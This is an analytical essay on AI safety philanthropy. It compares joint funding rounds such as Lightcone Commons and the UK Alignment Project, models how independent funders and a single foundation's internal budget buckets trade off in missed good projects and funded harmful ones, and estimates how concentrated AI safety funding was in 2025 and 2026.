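Each funder enters a funding order by stating which project should get the first dollars, when the next project becomes equally good, and so on until the money runs out. A funder can also list evaluators in this order and let them choose the projects. Suppose a funder with $10 million wants to give a project up to $150,000, and a funder with $5 million wants to give it up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the larger funder pays the remaining $50,000, so the larger funder gives about $116,700 in total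 and the smaller funder about $33,300.

Lightcone Commons also has a penalty for broken promises. Funders can change their minds or leave until the round ends, when they lock in their amounts and have two months to pay. Habryka says that any funder who fails to pay in that time will never take part again. The penalty makes sense for a funder that wants to share costs every few months, but a funder that was planning to leave anyway would lose little.

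The platform works much better for compromises than for trades. No funder can block another's grant, so if R wants to support a laboratory that H fears, H can only argue against it or make a private deal.

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others also put in $10 million. Habryka's tentative list of funders added up to roughly $24 million, and he expected them to give between $15 million and $25 million. By 1 November the platform expected about $45 million in grants, according to Manifund, but had published no results or total.

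### The Alignment Project and smaller joint calls

The UK AI Security Institute runs a simpler arrangement. Its Alignment Project uses money from governments, companies and philanthropists to offer researchers up to £1 million each. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and in February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million and the first 60 grants. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the new money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

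Here the backers pool their money and the institute oversees the choice of projects. OpenAI said its contribution would increase the number of projects funded but not affect which ones the institute picked, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That promise matters because OpenAI builds the kind of systems the researchers study. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

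Every grant in the project goes to alignment, so a funder that wants to hedge between Models A and B has to fund governance elsewhere. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) was one opportunity to do so. It offered around $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

| Joint round | Money | Who chooses the grants |
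|---|---|---|
| SFF main round, 2026 | $63.13 million recommended | Twelve recommenders, with figures from the two funders |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | About $45 million expected | Each funder, directly or through evaluators |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | UK AISI |
| Middle powers call | About $10 million | Astralis, in collaboration with Macroscopic |

### What happens to funging inside a round

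A joint round makes funging visible and, to some extent, fair. Suppose H and R bring $100 million and $200 million to Lightcone Commons, and R alone wants to fund a $3 million alignment project. If H adds the project to its order, H pays $1 million and R's share falls to $2 million. R's spare $1 million goes to the next item on R's list. The project gets no extra money, so the funging rate is 1.

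But R also pays two-thirds of the cost of any project that H would have funded and R likes too. Each funder displaces some of the other's money. The platform simulates how they would split each project's cost, so both can see in advance where the displaced money will go, which H would have to guess outside a round.

Under this system, Alice and Bob would each pay $5 million for the audit if their budgets were equal, and each would get 16 units of good. Bob could still leave the audit off his list, hoping that Alice would pay for all of it and he would get 18. But Alice would see the change and could remove the audit from her list too, which would leave each of them with 12. The round ends only when every funder has approved its own final grants, so Bob can't gain just by moving last.

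Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, admits that funders and evaluators can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do so without being obvious. Mowshowitz has served as an SFF recommender four times and credits SFF with shutting out people who try. This assurance is weaker than a proof and depends on the participants knowing one another well, so it may not hold if many new donors join.

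The funders might also keep adjusting to each other endlessly. If H sees the simulated grants and moves money to governance, R may respond by moving money to alignment. Habryka thinks such cycles are unlikely and would settle them by arranging a compromise or removing a funder. Brandt and colleagues' convergence proof is some reassurance, though H and R might only settle at the same 200/100 split they would reach without the platform.

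Sometimes the platform builds in funging. Funders can give chosen people a budget for urgent grants between rounds. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the urgent budget. The project gets no extra money, but it gets $10,000 sooner and keeps it even if the round turns the project down.

A funder could accept a balanced set of joint grants and then undo that balance with its other giving, especially if the joint round is a small part of its budget. The hedge therefore holds only if the funders also agree not to offset it outside the round.

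For donors outside a joint round, its most useful product may be a public list of the work it left unfunded. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations beyond what Tallinn would pay for. A donor who picks a project from this list knows that the round did not fund it, so the gift is unlikely to displace Tallinn's money that year.

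### What pooling costs in independence

Joint rounds save funders a lot of work, but they also lead several funders to rely on the same evaluators. Suppose two funders each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a good project. Both will miss it 9 per cent of the time if they search separately and their mistakes are unrelated, but 30 per cent of the time if they rely on one evaluator who is equally likely to overlook it.

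Mowshowitz hopes that Lightcone Commons will reduce correlated mistakes, which he expects from new donors who give their money to cautious, bureaucratic grantmakers. This is plausible as long as the evaluators disagree and funders choose different ones. Debates between evaluators can also help H and R find out whether they disagree about Model A because one of them has missed some evidence. But evaluators who read one another's notes and argue before they decide will tend to make similar mistakes, even if they make fewer.

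Recommenders are also short of time. In SFF's 2026 round, they faced more than 200 applications after an initial filter and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the whole task, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt that the process was breaking down. Lightcone Commons tries to avoid this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field. Evaluators should then have more time for each application they read, but fewer people will read each one.

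A shared administrator is another common point of failure. According to Manifund, the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the S-Process, acknowledged in September 2026 that the round had caused confusion and delays. The company had also declined to facilitate some applications that evaluators had recommended. In October, SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, and the funders declined to pay the rest of the grant. Funders with separate processes might have made the same decision, but the recipient would have had more than one chance at funding.

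Survival and Flourishing Corp now consults a panel of nine outside organisations on disputed grants. It asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive, negative or abstaining opinion. The panel can't veto grants, which limits the harm if its members share a blind spot. A funder with unusual views may still see its favourite projects disputed most often.

Lightcone Commons lets funders bring their own evaluators, which preserves more independence than the other arrangements. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours. One who has to work out which of the platform's evaluators to trust should allow about ten hours, and one who wants to choose projects directly should allow about fifty. Busy donors will probably take one of the shorter routes, and those without their own evaluator will then choose from the same list of evaluators,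 which makes their decisions less independent.

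## Several independent funders compared with one funder's internal buckets

Funders could go beyond sharing a list of evaluators and merge into one foundation that reserves an internal bucket for each model of AI risk.

Suppose three foundations have $300 million in total, whether they merge or stay separate. If they merge, one foundation owns all the money. Its board has a credence of 0.6 in Model A, so it puts $180 million in an alignment bucket and $120 million in a governance bucket. The board can change these sums later. If they stay separate, each foundation owns $100 million, and their credences in Model A are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. None can move another's money or veto how it is spent.

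If each of the three funders splits its budget in proportion to its credences, they give 90/10, 60/40 and 30/70, so the field totals are also 180/120. The two hedges look the same until someone makes a mistake or changes their mind.

### The case for separate funders

In July 2026 Jack Lewars argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. He disclosed that his advisory business and his fund could both benefit.

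Lewars compares a dominant funder to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. His test is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one withdrew. If nobody could, one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether a group survives, and the group starts planning around that person. Lewars has been in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea.

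The field also inherits the dominant funder's blind spots, and a scandal or a fall in that funder's assets hurts every grantee at once. The collapse of the FTX Foundation did great damage even though it supplied a fairly small part of the money. One office is unlikely to be good at judging both $100,000 seed grants and $100 million grants, which need different timetables and attitudes to risk. Smaller organisations also tend to follow the largest funder's view of which causes and groups are worth evaluating.

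A single large foundation could get some of these benefits by running a seed programme with its own rules and deadlines. But no internal structure can protect grantees if the funder loses its money or reputation.

Influence over what gets evaluated is harder to assess. In 2016 Open Philanthropy listed the chance to affect how people discuss philanthropy as a reason for one funder to build up staff in many causes. That influence is welcome if the funder has good judgement, but a hedger is trying not to rely on any one funder's judgement.

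*EA Funds organisational update* gave similar reasons for separating EA Funds from Open Philanthropy, namely the hope of more diverse perspectives, less reliance on a single funder among small and medium-sized projects, and more willingness to disagree with Open Philanthropy. When a reader asked how EA Funds would ensure diverse perspectives, the reply was that EA Funds had no explicit plan to do so and would fund whatever looked most cost-effective. Separate ownership makes it easier for funders to disagree, but they may still think alike.

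### Missed projects and harmful ones

Lewars also thinks several smart people will hedge better in separate organisations than in one office. If three funders each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a good project, as assumed earlier, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³).

A harmful project also has three chances to be funded. If each funder wrongly backs it 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent.

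Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, call a group a polyarchy if any member can approve a project, and a hierarchy if every level must approve it. A committee can also require more than one approval but fewer than all.

| Who must approve | Good projects missed | Harmful projects backed |
|---|---|---|
| One funder alone | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14.3% |
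| Any two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.01% |

Sah and Stiglitz worked out which rule is better for two deciders. Let a be the share of proposals that are good, x₁ the benefit of a good one and x₂ the harm of a bad one. Let p₁ be the chance that a decider approves a good proposal and p₂ the chance that the same person approves a bad one. It is better to let either decider approve than to require both when

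a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂)

The two rules give different results only when the deciders disagree, and the formula tests whether the projects they disagree about do more good than harm on average. With the figures above, p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.05, so either funder should be free to act alone unless the potential harm, (1 − a)x₂, is more than 4.4 times the potential good, ax₁.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the same two economists judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible than those that don't. They were considering whole economies, and their judgement may not carry over to AI funding, because a misguided AI project could do damage far exceeding its budget, while a failed factory mostly loses what it cost to build.

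Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested the theory on more than 150,000 stock purchases by 609 mutual funds. Funds that let any manager buy alone missed fewer good stocks than funds whose managers had to agree, but bought more bad ones. Only 52 funds let managers buy alone, and hardly any changed structure during the period, so other differences between the funds may explain part of the result. Still, each fund's managers shared an employer, which suggests that an organisation can get the effects of separate deciders without splitting up.

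Unfamiliar projects probably benefit most from review by several funders. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, notes that nearly every major office-equipment company saw no attractive market in photocopying, and Xerox was the exception. If each funder rejects a strange but good project 80 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of three independent funders accepts it is 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single funder.

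A fixed total budget makes extra approvals less valuable, because the money for them has to come from the weakest grants. Suppose a good project does 10 units of good, a harmful one does 10 units of harm, and the same money would otherwise do 6 units of good. Funding another good project then gains only 4 units, while funding a harmful one loses 16. Moving from one funder to three is worthwhile only if harmful proposals are less than about three-quarters as common as good ones. Without the budget limit, the move would be worthwhile even if harmful proposals were almost three times as common as good ones.

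### When funders make the same mistakes

All these figures depend on the funders' mistakes being unrelated. Suppose instead that the three funders sometimes reach the same verdict because the same evaluator or papers persuaded them, and judge separately the rest of the time.

| How often the verdict is shared | Good projects all three miss | Harmful projects at least one backs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% | 14.3% |
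| 25% of the time | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| 50% of the time | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| 75% of the time | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Always | 30% | 5% |

Shared verdicts reduce the benefit of separation and the danger of it at the same rate, until three funders do exactly what one would.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally correlated, however. Funders who read the same papers could easily overlook the same odd-looking project, while enthusiasm for a harmful one might come from a single programme officer. If verdicts on good projects coincide 75 per cent of the time and verdicts on harmful ones are independent, the three funders miss 23.2 per cent of the good projects and back 14.3 per cent of the harmful ones. Separation then brings only a quarter of the reduction in missed good projects that full independence would bring, but the full increase in harmful projects funded.

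Lewars accepts that new foundations won't add much if they all hire from the same small pool of people. He thinks the pool is larger than it looks, and points to roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Those workers widen the pool for global health, but probably few of them have worked on AI.

Correlation matters for funders' general competence as well as for single projects. Sah compares dividing authority among many people to dividing an investor's wealth among several managers chosen from one pool. If the managers act independently and there are no economies of scale, adding managers leaves the average return unchanged but makes it vary less. With three independent managers, the standard deviation of the return is 58 per cent as large as with one. If the managers' results have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 82 per cent.

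As Karnofsky argued, a charity shouldn't mind swings for their own sake, but Sah minds them because a bad enough period can do lasting damage. If one year of poor grants closes the few groups that study AI-enabled coups, a better grantmaker the next year will have nobody to fund.

### The unilateralist's curse

The rise from 5 to 14.3 per cent is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several people can each take an action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone, the one who thinks most highly of the action decides whether it happens, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value.

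In their model, each of N people estimates an initiative's true value, V, with a random error. Each acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, the chance that somebody acts anyway is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. Suppose V is −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, somebody does about half the time.

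Other funders' refusals are evidence against a project, as with the winner's curse. We can use the earlier error rates to ask when a project that only one funder supports is still worth backing.

| Number of funders that considered the project | A lone backer is right only if the harm on offer is less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 times the good |
| 3 | 1.4 times the good |
| 5 | 0.14 times the good |

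If harmful proposals are a tenth as common as good ones, a funder who is the only one of five to favor a proposal should still fund it as long as the harm from a harmful project is less than 1.4 times the benefit from a good one. It's reasonable to bet that governance research meets this condition, but much less reasonable for a project that might publish a dangerous technique.

Lewars takes the curse seriously but thinks it is a stronger argument against having hundreds of funders than against having a few. He expects there to be fewer than fifteen of comparable size. Even fourteen looks like too many on these figures, because going from four funders to fourteen cuts the share of good projects missed from 0.8 per cent to almost zero but raises the share of harmful ones backed from 18.5 to 51 per cent. Three or four funders are enough to catch nearly all the good projects.

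### Lifting the curse without a merger

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is for everyone to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing may not settle the disagreement, and it is risky when the disagreement is about whether to reveal dangerous information.

The second is for each person to ask what the project would be worth if they were the only one to favour it. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid less than their own estimate. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, someone acting alone should proceed whenever their estimate is above zero. Two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require 1. Sah likewise expects separate deciders to need stricter standards than deciders who check one another's approvals.

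The third option is for members to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They could hold a vote, follow an existing institution or give the decision to one person. In a simulation with five people, a majority vote produced results close to those expected with perfect knowledge.

Bostrom and colleagues examine a rule that gives the decision to the tallest person in the group, so Lewars is wrong to write that none of their paper's remedies empowers a single decision-maker. The rule removed most of the loss in their simulation, because one person deciding alone has no bias towards action. They still found it unattractive, partly because it exposes the group to that person's errors. Lewars makes the same complaint about a dominant funder.

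He has a better reply, which is that a few funders who compare notes are hardly acting unilaterally, while a lone funder has no peer who can talk it out of a mistake. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. It reports eight studies whose participants included elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People usually acted alone too readily, but they did so less when only a few people could act and those few knew that the stakes were high, because they didn't want sole responsibility for a disaster. The studies used scenarios and economic games, so real grantmakers with a budget to spend may be bolder.

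*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also makes a case for leaving the curse alone. It points to Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although officials with access to them would probably have voted against it.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that the unilateralist's curse could have helped only by counteracting excessive deference. AI safety funders would need to know whether they currently defer too much or too little. Grantmakers who are short of time probably turn down a lot of good work, which favours letting one enthusiastic funder make ordinary grants without the others' agreement.

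### What one owner does better

A single foundation can enforce loans and other bargains between its buckets, whereas separate foundations must rely mainly on reputation. A single foundation also spends less on overheads. If a programme costs $2 million a year to run, one foundation with two programmes spends $4 million, while three foundations with two programmes each spend $12 million in total. The extra $8 million is less than 3 per cent of the $300 million, but the extra people may be harder to find, because six programmes need three times as many experienced leads as two. Lewars expects new foundations to poach senior staff from existing ones and to make worse grants at first.

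Sah warns, however, that coordination inside a large organisation brings its own delays and misunderstandings. Lewars adds that one office can't grow fast enough to handle a sudden, large increase in donations. Coefficient Giving made over $1 billion of grants in 2025, and he doubts that any large organisation can more than double its grantmaking in a year. The Gates Foundation took roughly 25 years to reach its present level. Donations that haven't been granted by the time dangerous AI systems arrive provide no hedge.

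The case for a merger is clearer for large projects. Suppose a good project costs $250 million. The single foundation can pay for it and approves it 70 per cent of the time. The three foundations can afford it only if all of them join, which happens 34 per cent of the time if they judge separately. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since any one participant can block the project. Separate funders are therefore more likely than one funder to support small projects and less likely to support very large ones.

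A single funder is also less likely to pay for the same thing twice. EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors with $10,000 each who like the same two charities, each of which can use $10,000. If the donors can't talk and choose at random, half the time they pick the same charity and leave the other with nothing. With three donors and three charities, at least one charity gets nothing 78 per cent of the time. Real foundations can talk, but Lewars says it's not unheard of for two grantmakers to write large cheques to the same organisation.

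### Fixed buckets and inconsistent exchange rates

A single funder wastes much of its advantage if it never moves money between its buckets. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere considers a funder that gives each cause the same fixed sum every year, even though the quality of the opportunities changes.

The table applies his argument to a foundation with one bucket for alignment and one for governance, showing how much work each would gain or lose if $1 million moved between them.

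| Year | Alignment work | Governance work |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 units | 3 units |
| Second | 2 units | 6 units |

In the first year the foundation keeps its last $1 million in governance, so it chooses 3 units of governance work over 5 units of alignment work. That choice makes sense only if a unit of alignment work is worth less than 0.6 units of governance work. In the second year it keeps its last $1 million in alignment, so it chooses 2 units of alignment work over 6 units of governance work. This makes sense only if a unit of alignment work is worth more than 3 units of governance work, so no single exchange rate fits both choices.

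The foundation could have moved $1 million to alignment in the first year and $1 million back to governance in the second, gaining 3 units of each kind of work for the same total spending. Someone certain of either model would have preferred this.

Trades between the buckets would fix this, but Sempere dislikes relying on them because the exchange rate would depend on which side bargained harder. He would rather estimate the value of work in each cause and then equalise the value of the last dollar across causes and years. He thinks a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could develop better estimates for less than $10 million. He admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes most AI safety.

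Open Philanthropy considered a looser rule, under which it would do an unusually large amount of good by one worldview's standards if that meant giving up a modest and ordinary amount by another's. Sempere finds this inelegant. The rule would prevent the most glaring misallocations, but Open Philanthropy would probably miss a chance to swap 3 units for 5.

Some defenders of buckets reply that worldviews can be too different to have any exchange rate. That may be true of buckets for animals and future generations, but it is much less convincing for Models A and B, because the same board wants to prevent both kinds of catastrophe and has a credence in each model. If that credence is a firm 60/40, the board has little justification for keeping the bucket sizes fixed.

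Sempere's objection also applies to separate funders. A foundation that supports only alignment and another that supports only governance divide the field's money as rigidly as fixed buckets do, and they have no shared board to arrange a swap. The inconsistency disappears only if some funder supports both fields and moves its money as opportunities change.

### Who can close a bucket

Because the single foundation's board can move money, it can also abandon the hedge. Suppose both arrangements start with totals of 180/120. In one, the single foundation's board reads some persuasive papers and its credence in Model A rises from 0.6 to 0.9. In the other, the middle one of the three separate foundations changes its mind in the same way.

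| Arrangement | Field totals afterwards |
|---|---|
| One foundation with adjustable buckets | 270/30 |
| Three foundations that offset one another | 200/100 |
| Three foundations that each split their own budget | 210/90 |
| One foundation with binding buckets | 180/120 |

Governance loses three-quarters of its money when a single foundation's board changes its mind, but keeps most of it when there are three foundations, because the other two can't redirect the budget of the one that favours governance. If the papers were right, the first row is the best outcome and the other arrangements respond too little, but a hedger also has to consider the case where the papers were wrong.

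One foundation can do worse than three, even though it could promise to leave its buckets alone. Sah and Stiglitz argue that someone with the right to intervene also has an obligation to do so when things look bad, and must gather the information to judge when that is. A hierarchy therefore matches a group of separate deciders only if it makes binding commitments not to intervene. Good Ventures' exit from several areas in 2024 shows that a funder without such commitments can drop whole programmes.

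A board could make the commitment credible by putting the governance money in a trust with its own trustees. But that would create a second funder, and the board would lose the power to enforce trades and to shift money as opportunities change.

### How funging changes the comparison

When the three foundations offset one another, they can behave much like a single funder. The foundation with a credence of 0.9 gives 100/0, the one with 0.3 gives 0/100, and the middle one gives 80/20 to reach the 180/120 it wants. If the third foundation's credence then rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the grants stay the same, because the middle foundation's view determines the division as a single board's would.

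So three funders with different models of AI risk may provide less diversity than you would expect from their mission statements. They still choose projects separately, which protects against oversights within each field. The limits in the last table also still apply, because offsetting stops once a funder has no money left to move. But the funders lose their separate influence over the balance between the fields.

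The opposite problem arises if each funder expects another to pay. The 2.7 per cent figure assumes that all three foundations examine every project. Suppose instead that each skips half the projects, chosen independently, because it believes another foundation is examining them. Each then misses a good project 65 per cent of the time, and all three miss it 27.5 per cent of the time. Three funders that rely on one another like this are hardly better at finding good projects than one funder that examines everything.

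Independent funders can leave gaps even in the middle of a field. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, written for EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund before the fund closed, called it surprising that no other funder specialised in technical AI safety work aimed at global catastrophic risks. For a significant share of that work, the fund was the most obvious place to apply and sometimes the only one. A single foundation with an alignment bucket would at least know who was responsible for considering such work.

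Public lists of what each funder has examined and declined would help funders coordinate. But they would also make the funders' verdicts more alike, since a project that one respected funder has turned down starts at a disadvantage with the next. Funders would do better to reveal early which projects they are examining, but withhold their opinions until the others have formed their own.

### Which arrangement hedges better

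Separate funders hedge better than one funder's internal buckets when the main danger is that a single board is wrong, either about Model A or about which projects to support. This requires that the funders be few, evaluate projects independently, and hire people who disagree, and that most projects be cheap enough for one funder to pay for alone. Much of the work under Model B fits this description because governance grants are typically small and a bad one usually wastes money without doing much harm.

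One funder's internal buckets hedge better than several independent funders when the best projects need most of the field's money, or when good opportunities shift between alignment and governance. They also help when one reckless grant could do great damage, because no rival can fund what the board has refused. These advantages depend on the board letting its buckets trade with each other while committing to keep them all open, which few boards will find easy.

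Whether a funder should split also depends on its size. Lewars suggests, without a developed model, that splitting is defensible for organisations giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year and essential for those giving billions. Dividing H's $100 million among three new foundations would mostly add overheads. H could do more for the field by staying separate from R than by splitting itself.

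Funders that stay separate can still adopt a committee rule under which any one of three can back an ordinary project, but a project that looks dangerous needs the support of two. If they can tell the two kinds apart and their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss 2.7 per cent of good ordinary projects, compared with 30 per cent for a single funder, and back 0.7 per cent of harmful projects that look dangerous, compared with 5 per cent. The rule requires three reviews of each project, and about a fifth of the good projects that look dangerous are lost. One foundation could run the same system with three internal teams if its board let any one team approve an ordinary grant even when the other two objected.

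## How independent AI safety funders are of one another

Jack Lewars wants several funders the size of Coefficient Giving, but he acknowledges in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that AI safety funding could already be called diverse. Its funders include Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Astralis. But a list of funders doesn't show how much each one gives or whether it decides independently.

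### One large funder and a dozen smaller ones

Manifund keeps a running estimate of what each funder gives to AI safety. These are its figures for November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
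| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share was 72 per cent in 2025 and will probably be 54 per cent in 2026. If it had stopped giving in 2025, the other funders would have needed to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total steady. In 2026 they would need to give 2.2 times as much.

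A common measure of concentration is the effective number of funders:

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one funder's share of the total. Ten equal funders give an N of 10, but if one of the ten has almost all the money, N is close to 1. For 2025 the squares are

0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

so N is about 1.85. For 2026 the squares add up to 0.33, of which Coefficient Giving alone accounts for 0.29, and N is about 3.0.

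The field is now about as concentrated as one with three equal funders, but it is more fragile because losing its largest funder would remove more than a third of its money. Large projects also have fewer possible funders than small ones. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than any other funder, except the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, is expected to give in all of 2026.

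### How far to trust the figures

Manifund reached $409 million by adding the totals of two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. The second list's total fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but grantees will spend some of that later. Epoch AI's $68 million, for example, covers three years.

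The other large figures for 2026 are less certain. The OpenAI Foundation aims to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, most of which are unrelated to AI safety. In June it was finalising over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic Ventures describes its $100 million as a ceiling that covers investments and animal welfare as well as AI grants. Astralis publishes no totals, so Manifund relied on a job advertisement, which said that Astralis had raised more than $60 million by August and hoped for about $100 million by the end of the year.

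Some money appears twice because some funders give to or through others. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons.

The table leaves out governments and AI companies, including the backers of the British Alignment Project. It also leaves out Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that has promised $500 million over five years. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the coalition's aim as reducing wealthy AI developers' control over the technology. That aim resembles one half of Model B, although MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* also lists the arts, labour and education among the coalition's interests.

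| Change to the figures | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 1.85 |
| 2025, with Coefficient Giving at $351 million | 2.0 |
| 2026, Manifund's figures | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 2.4 |
| 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation at $130 million and Longview at $100 million | 2.5 |
| 2026, without Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund | 2.8 |
| 2026, with Humanity AI at $100 million | 3.3 |

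Double counting hardly matters, because the funders involved are small. The OpenAI Foundation matters far more, because about half of the apparent improvement since 2025 depends on it and it has not yet shown which AI safety projects it supports.

### The same money behind different names

Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is Coefficient Giving's main donor, also shared the cost of SFF's 2026 round with Jaan Tallinn. Both support Lightcone Commons too, where Moskovitz planned to put about $5 million into the first round. Sorting this money by donor instead of by fund lowers N for 2026 only slightly, from 3.0 to 2.9. (This assumes that Moskovitz's share isn't already part of Coefficient Giving's billion.)

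Funders also finance other grantmakers. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 handed it a programme of grants for people changing careers. BlueDot offers to introduce promising new groups to Coefficient Giving and Longview.

FAR.AI makes grants too, with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page. It considers only researchers nominated by established experts. It also sits on the panel that advises on SFF's disputed grants, and SFF and Coefficient Giving are both among its main supporters, so it's hard to say how many independent opinions these funders represent.

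A less visible link between the funders is Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) announced that Tallinn led its first large fundraising round and that Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. Tallinn and the Center invested again in the next round, which Anthropic says was led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. The four funders with ties to the first round, Coefficient Giving, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, account for 85 per cent of the 2025 total and 64 per cent of the 2026 total.

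Anthropic shares don't pay for all this giving. Moskovitz and Tallinn were already rich from Facebook and Skype, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. But a fall in Anthropic's value could shrink several of these budgets at once.

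### The same advice

Coefficient Giving also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts the amount at over $200 million that year, across all causes. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its AI work in 2026 draws on dozens of these other funders. Each can turn down a recommendation, but can only choose among projects that it or Coefficient Giving has come across.

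The smaller funders are also well connected. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, advises the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. Vilhelm Skoglund, the president of Astralis, has a profile on Longview Philanthropy's team pages. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, both evaluate projects for Lightcone Commons. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, several of its managers planned to keep making grants through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

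Such links don't prove that one funder follows another. Shared grantees don't either, since good judges working separately will often pick the same strong group. Astralis's job advertisement, *AI Governance Fund Lead*, is better evidence. It asks the new hire to build in-house expertise, "reducing reliance on external recommendations". Astralis evidently thought it relied too much on other people's recommendations.

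Manifund's staff estimates for AI safety funders add up to about 140 full-time people, 75 of them at Coefficient Giving. Rival funders mostly hire from this small group and from the organisations it funds. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety work at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The foundation has named only three people who work on AI resilience, so it would probably have to rely on outside advisers or make very large grants to give away $250 million.

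Manifund lists SFF as the only one of the six largest funders open to general applications. The others find most projects through their own research or invite proposals on set topics. A founder unknown to their staff may therefore have only one real chance at a large grant.

Counting funders can also understate how many people make funding decisions. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants, and Manifund lets its regrantors act alone. An unusual $100,000 project may have dozens of possible backers, while a $50 million one has a handful.

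### Where the funders really differ

The funders differ most clearly in where their money comes from. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. An early recruitment page for the Astralis Foundation described it as the project of one major European philanthropist, but it now pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. The GTR fund's money comes from the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who has committed €50 million over three to seven years. The OpenAI Foundation differs most from Astralis, because its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

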